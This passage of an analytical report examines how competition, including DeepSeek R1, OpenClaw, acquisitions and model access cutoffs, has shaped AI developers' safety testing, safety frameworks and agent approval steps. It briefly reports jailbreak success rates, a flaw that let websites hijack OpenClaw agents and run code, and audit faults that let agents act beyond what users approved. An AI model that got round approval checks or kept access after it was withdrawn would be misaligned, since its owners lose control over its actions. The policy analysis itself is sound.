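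OpenAI had already shown o1's successors, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. According to Quartz, in December it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* covers what Altman promised after that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 and o3-mini |
| January 4, 2025 | Outsiders start trying to jailbreak a nearly final o3-mini |
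| January 17 | Altman announces that o3-mini is final and will ship in about "a couple of weeks" |
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 23 | Altman promises o3-mini to ChatGPT's free users |
| January 26 | Altman promises subscribers to ChatGPT Plus 100 o3-mini queries a day |
| January 27 | Technology shares fall worldwide |
| January 28 | Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
| January 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, with 150 queries a day for Plus subscribers |

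The market fell a week after R1 came out, as investors considered what it meant for American AI developers and for chipmakers such as Nvidia. Fortune (2025) described the hype as having "snowballed". Altman replied that R1 was impressive for its price and that the new competition was invigorating. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) prints his reply in full.

On January 31 Wired reported that OpenAI was launching o3-mini "ahead of its originally planned schedule", as quoted in investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today*. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule.

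The dates support OpenAI's account. It launched at the end of January, as it had planned in December, and exactly two weeks after Altman's January 17 post, which said "a couple of weeks". Altman wrote the post, reproduced in Windows Central's *It's very good*, three days before R1 came out, so he can't have written it to disguise a rushed response. Wired may still be right about an internal date, since Altman could have meant the first days of February. In that case, R1 brought the launch forward by a few days. R1 might also have stopped OpenAI from letting the date slip.

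The December schedule is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024 and OpenAI may already have had it in mind when it set the schedule.

If Altman did pull up some releases, the full o3 wasn't one of them. OpenAI had planned to release it shortly after o3-mini but didn't do so until April 16. A better candidate is deep research, an o3-based ChatGPT agent for research tasks, which OpenAI launched only days after o3-mini. OpenAI had given no public date for it, so its launch date can't be compared with an earlier plan, as o3-mini's can. OpenAI also released an agent called Operator on January 23, but that was three days after R1, probably too soon to be a response.

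### What R1 seems to have changed

The timing points most clearly to R1's influence on pricing. OpenAI had never offered a reasoning model to free users of ChatGPT, and Altman promised them one three days after DeepSeek began giving R1 away. Then, between January 26 and January 31, OpenAI raised the daily limit for Plus subscribers from the promised 100 queries to 150. Their limit with o1-mini had been 50, according to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement doesn't attribute these changes to DeepSeek, and OpenAI had been cutting prices for years. But a company can raise a usage limit within hours of a rival's release, which is too little time to speed up work on a model.

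R1 also made Altman more conciliatory about openness. In a Reddit Q&A on the day o3-mini launched, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the company's highest priority (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. R1 may well have contributed to that release, but it came six months later and could have had many other causes.

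There is little sign that R1 shortened the safety testing of o3-mini, because much of the outside testing came before R1's release. Researchers had until January 10 to apply to test OpenAI's new models, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, and Altman thanked the testers on January 17. OpenAI (2025) reports in o3-mini's system card that outsiders' attempts to jailbreak the model succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, close to the rates for o1-mini (3.7%) and GPT-4o (4.0%) but nearly double the rate for o1 (1.9%).

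Some of those tests used a nearly final version instead of the one OpenAI launched. OpenAI judged that the results still applied, because later training had made only small improvements. The system card doesn't give the hours that testers spent or list any tests that OpenAI dropped, so readers can't rule out that OpenAI cut some testing at the last minute.

o3-mini was also the first OpenAI model to receive a Medium risk rating for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated Medium. But this rating measured what the model could do alone, not what permissions a product gave it. R1 itself was a challenge on price and openness, and put no direct pressure on anyone's approval steps.

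### Less time for testing by April

Stronger evidence of reduced testing came on April 11, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

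The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change somewhat, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step for OpenAI than one more reasoning model, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. OpenAI gave a similar explanation four days after the newspaper's report, writing in its new safety framework that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. But people who had seen the testing complained that it had become less thorough, and automation doesn't resolve that complaint.

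Competition seems to have been a cause, but it didn't necessarily come from a maverick. The Financial Times' sources named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with. If they were right, a race among established developers could have shortened the tests even without DeepSeek.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A developer can also write its response to a maverick into its rules in advance. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added a procedure to its *Preparedness Framework* for loosening its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones. The framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while one rated Critical could create a new kind of threat.

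If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision.

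The last condition would let OpenAI drop most of its safeguards if the rival had almost none, since OpenAI would still be more protective. The clause also covers Critical systems, for which OpenAI's ordinary rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In principle, one reckless competitor could lead OpenAI to relax even that rule.

A less noticed passage may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models and how well those companies protect them. Because this is part of the ordinary assessment, OpenAI could give some weight to a careless rival without invoking the competitor clause or making the special announcement it requires.

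In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities under the framework in an upcoming model, Astra. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has ever used the competitor clause.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind take rivals into account differently.

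| Developer | How rivals affect its rules | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May lower its safeguards if a rival's are not comparable | Must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Commits to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own fall short | May also pause in other circumstances |
| Google DeepMind | Treats weakly protected rival models as a sign that its own release adds little risk | Must judge the remaining risk acceptable |

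Anthropic had pledged to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be certain of safety. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its commitments about competitors apply to highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the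 competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

In its policy, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless. If five relevant competitors each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 33% of the time. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves it free not to pause, though it did delay a training run in November.

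Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its pledge because it expected such rivals, not because one had already forced it to. Similarly, in an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader races because it expects the follower to keep racing. The expectation may be reasonable, but it can weaken restraint before any maverick has broken it.

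Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most permissive wording of the three. When the company decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of similar public models. If those models have few safeguards, the company reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. The passage doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on this reasoning, or to keep its safeguards against misuse stronger than its rivals'. This version dates from April, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest in July.

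### Why a careless rival excuses less than it seems to

The reasoning behind these rules is sensible up to a point. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a closed model that refuses the same help inconveniences honest users and stops few criminals.

This reasoning works less well when several companies apply it. Suppose a poorly protected open-weight model enables 1,000 cyberattacks a year, and a developer that loosens its own safeguards would enable another 50. The developer could call that 5% increase small. If five developers reason the same way, the total rises by 25%.

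The reasoning fails almost completely for accidents. A criminal who can already use one model gains little from a second, but an agent that deletes files by mistake adds to the damage other agents do. A startup's decision to remove its approval step therefore gives Google no reason to think that removing its own would be harmless.

Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. For misalignment and for models that automate AI research, its test for deployment safeguards doesn't mention how well rivals protect their models, although its test for the security of model weights does. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction, since it covers self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking. OpenAI's framework counts restricted permissions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model, so the clause could in principle let OpenAI loosen those too. Most everyday permissions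 fall outside these frameworks anyway. An agent that deleted all of someone's email, for example, would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Always-on agents after OpenClaw

OpenClaw challenged the incumbents on autonomy directly, and by September 2026 Google was offering Gemini Spark and OpenAI its always-on Dots.

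The order of events is consistent with incumbents imitating OpenClaw, but they were already moving toward autonomous agents. OpenAI had released Operator a year before OpenClaw became popular, and Steinberger had expected the labs to launch something like OpenClaw. Without an earlier planned launch date for Dots or Spark, it is impossible to say whether OpenClaw sped up their release, or by how many months.

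OpenAI's connection with OpenClaw is easier to establish. Steinberger, writing for OpenClaw, describes running a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, which works on "shared product improvements". OpenAI also pays for some of the project's use of AI models and gave it Codex Security, a tool that finds and fixes security flaws. The tool should make OpenClaw's code safer, but it doesn't require the agent to get a person's approval before running a harmful command.

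Google copied the idea of a constantly available assistant but not OpenClaw's default of acting without asking, since Spark needs a person's approval for payments. For OpenAI, the most useful comparison is whether Dots ask before paying at a checkout, as ChatGPT Agent did at the end of 2025. If they don't, OpenAI has loosened that approval step since OpenClaw appeared, though possibly because its models had become more reliable. If they do, OpenAI has let its agents work alone for longer but kept that decision with the user.

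## Incumbents buy the rival or hire its people

An incumbent can also buy a bolder rival instead of matching it. Or it can make an acqui-hire, which means hiring the rival's key people, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the company.

The effect on autonomy depends on what the buyer does with the product. Suppose Google bought a startup whose agent pays bills without asking. Closing the product or adding an approval step would end the startup's role as a maverick. But if Google left the agent unchanged and put it on every Android phone, the practice of paying without asking would spread much further than the startup could have spread it alone.

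Google has far more to lose in a lawsuit than a startup does, which gives it more reason to require the approval step. But companies usually buy agent startups because they want to sell agents, and Google's security staff might make it confident enough to allow more autonomy.

### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

The best-known evidence that buyers shut down projects they acquire comes from *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma. They argue that an established firm may buy a project just to stop it, because a new product is worth less to a firm whose existing sales it would replace.

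Suppose, with invented figures, that a startup could finish a drug for $20 million and earn $30 million from it, so it would go ahead. An incumbent earns $100 million from an older drug, but would earn only $60 million if the startup's drug appeared. If the incumbent owned both drugs, it would earn $115 million in total. Finishing the new drug would add only $15 million, less than it costs, so the incumbent would stop the project. It would still pay up to $40 million for the project, the amount it would otherwise lose to competition, and the startup would accept anything above the $10 million profit it expected.

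To test this, Cunningham and colleagues followed about 16,000 drug projects that companies began between 1989 and 2010. They compared projects whose buyer already had a drug for the same market that worked the same way with projects whose buyer did not. Many drugs fail, so buyers in both groups should abandon some projects, but only buyers in the first group had an existing product to protect.

Development continued at a rate of 13.4% for the overlapping projects and 17.5% for the others. If the overlapping purchases included both killer acquisitions, where development never continued, and ordinary ones, where it continued at the 17.5% rate, then 23.4% of them were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions would be about 5.3% of the total. A different comparison raises the estimate to 7.4%.

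This is an inference from averages, so it doesn't show the motive behind any particular deal. The drop was larger where the buyer faced little competition, and overlapping deals clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify American merger authorities. Both patterns suggest that avoiding duplicate work wasn't the only reason buyers closed overlapping projects. The buyers also didn't seem to want the scientists, since only about 22% of the inventors went to work for them.

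### Why agents may be different

A drug company that buys a project usually gets its patents and can stop anyone else from finishing the drug. Agent frameworks have much weaker protection. Steinberger built his first version of OpenClaw in an hour, so a programmer who wanted a discontinued agent back could write a similar one.

Two other differences from the drug industry weaken an incumbent's motive to shut down an agent it buys. Stopping a drug saves the buyer the cost of clinical trials, while finishing an agent costs comparatively little. A second drug for the same disease also takes many of its sales from the first, but the market for agents is growing quickly, so an incumbent can hope to win new customers with the agent it buys.

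An AI incumbent could have a motive that the drug study doesn't consider. If an accident at a startup would turn the public against every developer, an incumbent might buy the startup to prevent such an accident. It would then gain from shutting down the startup's product even if that product took no sales from the incumbent's.

Killer acquisitions would also be harder to detect in AI. Drug trials leave a record that outsiders can follow for years, but a software company can close a startup's product and sell the same idea under its own brand a few months later.

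### OpenAI hires OpenClaw's creator

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, but OpenClaw stayed outside the company. Sam Altman announced that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents", according to *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026). Steinberger wrote on steipete.me that he had spent the week before his announcement talking to the major labs in San Francisco, and that people had been asking how they could invest. He wanted access to the newest models and research.

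The hire may have kept a competitor out of the market, since Steinberger could have raised money and built a company around OpenClaw. But he had already spent 13 years on one company and didn't want to build another, so he might not have started one anyway.

OpenClaw itself grew and became an American non-profit with a paid staff. *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, the project's announcement, describes the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as a major one. Microsoft and Nvidia built products on the software. OpenClaw says that Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", so an OpenAI employee directs a project that is supposed to be neutral between AI developers. OpenAI has promised to keep the project open and independent, but employing Steinberger gives the company more influence over it than its donation alone would.

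*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes the project's largest update so far, released on August 30. The update had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Version 2.0 was easier to install, had a rebuilt browser app and let several people share one agent's work. New users could connect an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish the setup by talking to the agent.

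Easier setup brings in people who know less about the risks, and the new safeguards did little to protect them by default. OpenClaw 2.0 included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it switched off, and it stored passwords and other secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register.

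### What the security audit found

In September OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which formed part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. The auditors searched the software with the help of OpenAI's Codex, and human experts reviewed the results. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), also machine-written, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities:

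| Severity | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 16 |
| Low | 6 |

OpenClaw repaired all those that it could act on.

Some of the recurring faults could undermine an approval step. The software sometimes checked one action or file and then used another, so an agent could do something the user hadn't approved. It also didn't always carry limits on permissions through a chain of requests, and an agent could keep access during a long task after its owner had withdrawn it.

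The audit is good evidence that OpenClaw became better at enforcing its own rules, but much weaker evidence that the agent became more restrained. Auditors of this kind look for places where software breaks its rules, and OpenClaw's rules let the agent run commands without asking.

### How far OpenClaw moderated

OpenClaw tightened some of its restrictions. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger writes that the maintainers narrowed the lists of what agents could do and accepted that some ordinary users would lose features. The project had received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. It published 535 of them and rejected 746 as invalid. Steinberger writes that most of the tightening dealt with threats in installations shared by several people, and that the maintainers did it because companies now depended on the software.

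This suggests that business users can make a project more cautious even when it earns little from them, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI made OpenClaw more cautious. Users also pushed for less caution. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), they complained when the maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach.

OpenAI's clearest influence is technical. OpenClaw now runs OpenAI's models through Codex by default, and Codex has a feature called Guardian that can check individual actions, a middle option between approving every request and approving none. OpenClaw has also added an automatic approval mode, which users have to turn on, according to OpenClaw's blog. It applies the owner's rules first, reviews low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and keeps a person involved.

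### Meta buys Manus and has to give it back

Manus is a closed commercial service, so its owner has much more control over it than anyone has over OpenClaw. It launched in March 2025 as an autonomous agent that browses the web, analyses data, writes code and produces reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 the startup turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

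Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. It praised Manus for building one of the leading autonomous agents and gave no sign of wanting to shut it down. Although Manus had moved to Singapore, Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, and in April 2026 they ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds.

The separation took months:

- From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).
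- That month Meta also told staff to phase Manus out, while the founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.
- On August 11, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had created since the acquisition. They had until August 23 to make copies.
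- By September 3, Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls this a rare unwinding of a high-profile international technology deal. China's order restored an independent maverick, as a merger authority might have wanted, but China was concerned about who would control the technology. The order did not require Manus to compete or to be careful.

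Meta owned Manus too briefly to show what it would eventually have done with it. The little evidence available points towards expansion. According to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), Manus launched personal agents inside messaging apps in February, starting with Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp. In August Manus promised new features that would "push the boundaries" of general agents "once again". That could mean Meta had held Manus back, or only that Manus wanted to reassure customers who had just heard that it might delete their data.

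### Four earlier acqui-hires

Large technology companies had already taken the leaders of several AI startups without buying the startups. The press reported these payments:

| Startup | What it made | Who hired its leaders | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Pi, a conversational chatbot | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million |
| Adept | Agents that operate office software | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million |
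| Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion |
| Windsurf | A coding tool with an agent | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion |

Most of the money went towards licences, which let the startups compensate their investors. The startups also survived in some form. Inflection turned to business customers, and Character.AI kept its service and most of its staff. Another startup, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf within days.

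Merger law doesn't easily cover these deals. American companies must notify the authorities of large purchases of shares or assets, but hiring a startup's staff isn't such a purchase, and a licence that leaves the startup free to license others generally isn't one either. The FTC reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review, and asked Amazon about its deal with Adept. The Justice Department reportedly examined Google's agreement with Character.AI. None of these inquiries had produced a public challenge by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using acqui-hires to escape review.

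In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and its models put little competitive pressure on Microsoft.

The European Commission regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but never ruled on its effects. Seven EU countries had asked it to investigate, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court held that the Commission couldn't accept them from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. Germany's competition authority later concluded that the deal resembled a merger but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

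An authority that wanted to protect an AI maverick would have to show that hiring a few people was a merger, and then that a startup with little revenue mattered to competition. Steinberger's move would be even harder to challenge, because OpenClaw wasn't a company and its software remained free to everyone.

### Whether absorption reduced autonomy

None of these six cases is clear evidence that an incumbent reduced autonomy by absorbing a rival. Inflection and Character.AI mainly made chatbots, so they reveal little about agents. In the others, the buyers continued the work. In March 2025, the Amazon lab led by Adept's former chief executive released Nova Act, which operates a web browser. That November, the team Google had hired from Windsurf launched Antigravity, in which several coding agents can work at once. Cognition, which bought the rest of Windsurf, was already selling an autonomous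 coding agent called Devin.

The hired people probably worked under stricter rules at Amazon and Google than they would have at a startup. Measuring that effect would require knowing which permissions their next product would have had if they had stayed independent. But the incumbents also gained agent expertise, and two of them soon used it to sell agents to a much larger market. For anyone worried about autonomy, that could easily outweigh a few extra approval steps.

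Hiring people doesn't secure them permanently either. Google's payment to Character.AI brought co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*.

Published code is even harder to take off the market. OpenClaw's open-source licence covers the versions already released, no matter who employs Steinberger. By late August, GitHub users had made about 81,000 forks, which are separate copies they can modify. Many are probably idle, but one active fork would be enough to continue the project.

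OpenAI could still affect what most people run, because Steinberger has a large say in the official version of OpenClaw and its default settings. If OpenAI told him to stop work, existing copies would keep running but would miss future security fixes unless other maintainers made them. An attempt to shut down OpenClaw might therefore leave its agents just as autonomous and easier to hijack. Meta, by contrast, could have switched off Manus for every user while it owned the company.

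## Incumbents cut off access to their models

OpenAI could hire Peter Steinberger, but it couldn't take OpenClaw's code off the market. That code doesn't work without a model, though, and nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An incumbent that supplies a bolder rival can therefore try to restrain it by ending sales, raising the price, forbidding certain uses or owners, or objecting to the product's name.

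### The dispute over OpenClaw's name

Steinberger first called his agent Clawdbot and gave it a lobster mascot. In January 2026 Anthropic told him to change the name, because it owned the name Claude and the trademark Clawd, which it used for Claude Code's logo.

Accounts differ on how hard Anthropic pushed Steinberger to rename Clawdbot. Drew's *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters* mentions legal threats. In Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*, Steinberger complained that the company had forced the change and wouldn't accept "Clawbot" either. But Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email* quotes him praising the company for having an employee write to him instead of its lawyers. Both can be true, since even a friendly email from a trademark's owner carries the threat of a lawsuit.

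Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. Anthropic had a sensible reason to object to the original name, because someone whose files a "Clawdbot" had deleted might well have blamed the maker of Claude. But a trademark claim does almost nothing to restrain autonomy. The project kept growing, and the agent could do everything it had done before.

### Anthropic ends flat-rate access

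Until April 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which cost a flat $20 to $200 a month. The alternative was Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to a model and the customer pays for each token. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that on April 4 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw and announced that other outside frameworks would follow. Users could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but at a higher price, because they had to pay for what they used.

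The increase could be steep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. An agent that read 50 million tokens and wrote 2 million in a month would cost $180, nine times the price of the cheapest subscription.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that the same job often cost Anthropic more through OpenClaw than through Anthropic's own tools. An agent sends much of the same material to the model again at every step. Anthropic's tools arrange their requests so that its servers can reuse earlier processing, but OpenClaw often didn't.

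It isn't clear how much money Anthropic was losing. The Next Web's April article estimated that one busy agent used $1,000 to $5,000 a day at API prices, while its May article, *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* (2026), suggested hundreds of dollars a month for a similar agent. API prices include a profit margin, so Anthropic's costs were probably lower than either figure. Still, even a few hundred dollars is far more than $20, so the cost explanation is believable.

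There are also signs of a competitive motive. Subscriptions still covered Claude Code, and Steinberger had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to change Anthropic's mind and, by their account, won only a week's delay. Steinberger accused the company of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source. However, Anthropic had already been rejecting subscription logins from another outside tool, OpenCode, so it wasn't singling out a project with ties to OpenAI. Moving users from OpenClaw to Claude Code would save Anthropic money and strengthen its own product, so the financial and competitive motives are hard to separate.

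Anthropic gave cost and capacity as its reasons, and safety doesn't seem to have been one. It could have cited a flaw disclosed in late January, which had let any website a user visited take over the agent and run code on the user's computer. It also kept selling Claude to anyone who paid by the token, whatever permissions their agent had. The higher price may have prevented a few accidents by leading people to run their agents for fewer hours, but it gave nobody a reason to turn approvals on.

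### OpenAI takes the opposite approach

On May 2, Sam Altman announced that people could use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw. The Next Web calculated that someone could run an agent this way for $23 a month, including $3 for an optional hosting service. It interpreted Anthropic's decision as a way to protect profit margins and OpenAI's as a bet on winning subscribers.

Anthropic's position then changed several times.

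| Date in 2026 | Whether Claude subscriptions covered OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| April 4 | Anthropic ends coverage |
| Late April | OpenClaw reports that Anthropic's staff allow it again, through Claude's command-line program |
| May | Anthropic announces that outside agents will move to separate monthly credits, worth $20 to $200, by June 15 |
| June 15 | Anthropic pauses that change, and outside agents keep using ordinary subscription limits |

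The source for the late April entry is OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by the technology site KOCPC. The source for the pause is Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), which gives no reason for it. BitsMinds, summarising a report in The Decoder, attributes the pause to developers' complaints, a looming price war with OpenAI and Anthropic's approaching stock market listing. That is plausible, since after the May announcement VentureBeat had found developers talking about moving to OpenAI.

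The retreat was uneven. Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic still charged by the token when the blogger connected a different framework, Pi, to his subscription. According to its *Legal and compliance*, Anthropic also still bars other developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps and may enforce this without notice.

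OpenClaw works within that rule by running Anthropic's own Claude Code program on the user's computer. Approvals remain under OpenClaw's control rather than Claude Code's, according to *Anthropic*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. So by November, subscribers could again run OpenClaw on Claude at a flat rate, and OpenClaw's own settings still determined when it asked for permission.

### Windsurf loses Claude

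In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than a week's notice. Bloomberg had reported days earlier that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf protested that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The motive is much clearer than in OpenClaw's case, and it had nothing to do with how much autonomy Windsurf gave its agent.

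Windsurf cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and let customers connect their own Claude accounts. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf soon found other suppliers of the older Claude models but still lacked the new Claude 4. The cutoff therefore hurt Windsurf mainly by denying it Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders that July.

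### Barring customers because of their owners

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't sell the model, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Singapore startup that is 60% owned by a Beijing company loses access even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect.

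Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives mainly security reasons for the restrictions. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also worried that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American developers, which is partly a commercial concern.

A rule about ownership is a crude way to restrain autonomy, because it excludes a Chinese-owned company that makes cautious hospital software but not an American startup whose agent never asks for approval.

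### Distillation

A company that can't get reliable access to Claude may still be able to copy some of its abilities through distillation. In this process, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

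The agencies describe how the companies got around the bans:

- They bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from.
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- They spread requests across many suppliers, with software that switched to another route when one stopped working.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that companies relying on distillation could never get ahead of the developers they copied.

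The advisory is stronger evidence that distillation happened than of how much it mattered. Some of its details are also imprecise. It dates DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. Its list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

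Chinese documents provide some separate evidence. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that this could undercut American limits on chip sales to China.

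Distillation weakens a cutoff because the copier needs access to the supplier's model only while collecting its answers. Once the copier has trained its own model on those answers, the supplier can't disable that model by withdrawing access. If the copier publishes the weights, everyone else can use the model too. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after barring Chinese-owned customers.

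The copier can also try many routes. If it tries 20 and Anthropic blocks each with an independent probability of 90%, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. But one route may carry too little data to be useful, and a supplier that recognises a pattern can close several at once. The agencies therefore advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which would spoil the training data but could also give an innocent customer bad answers.

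### What antitrust law allows

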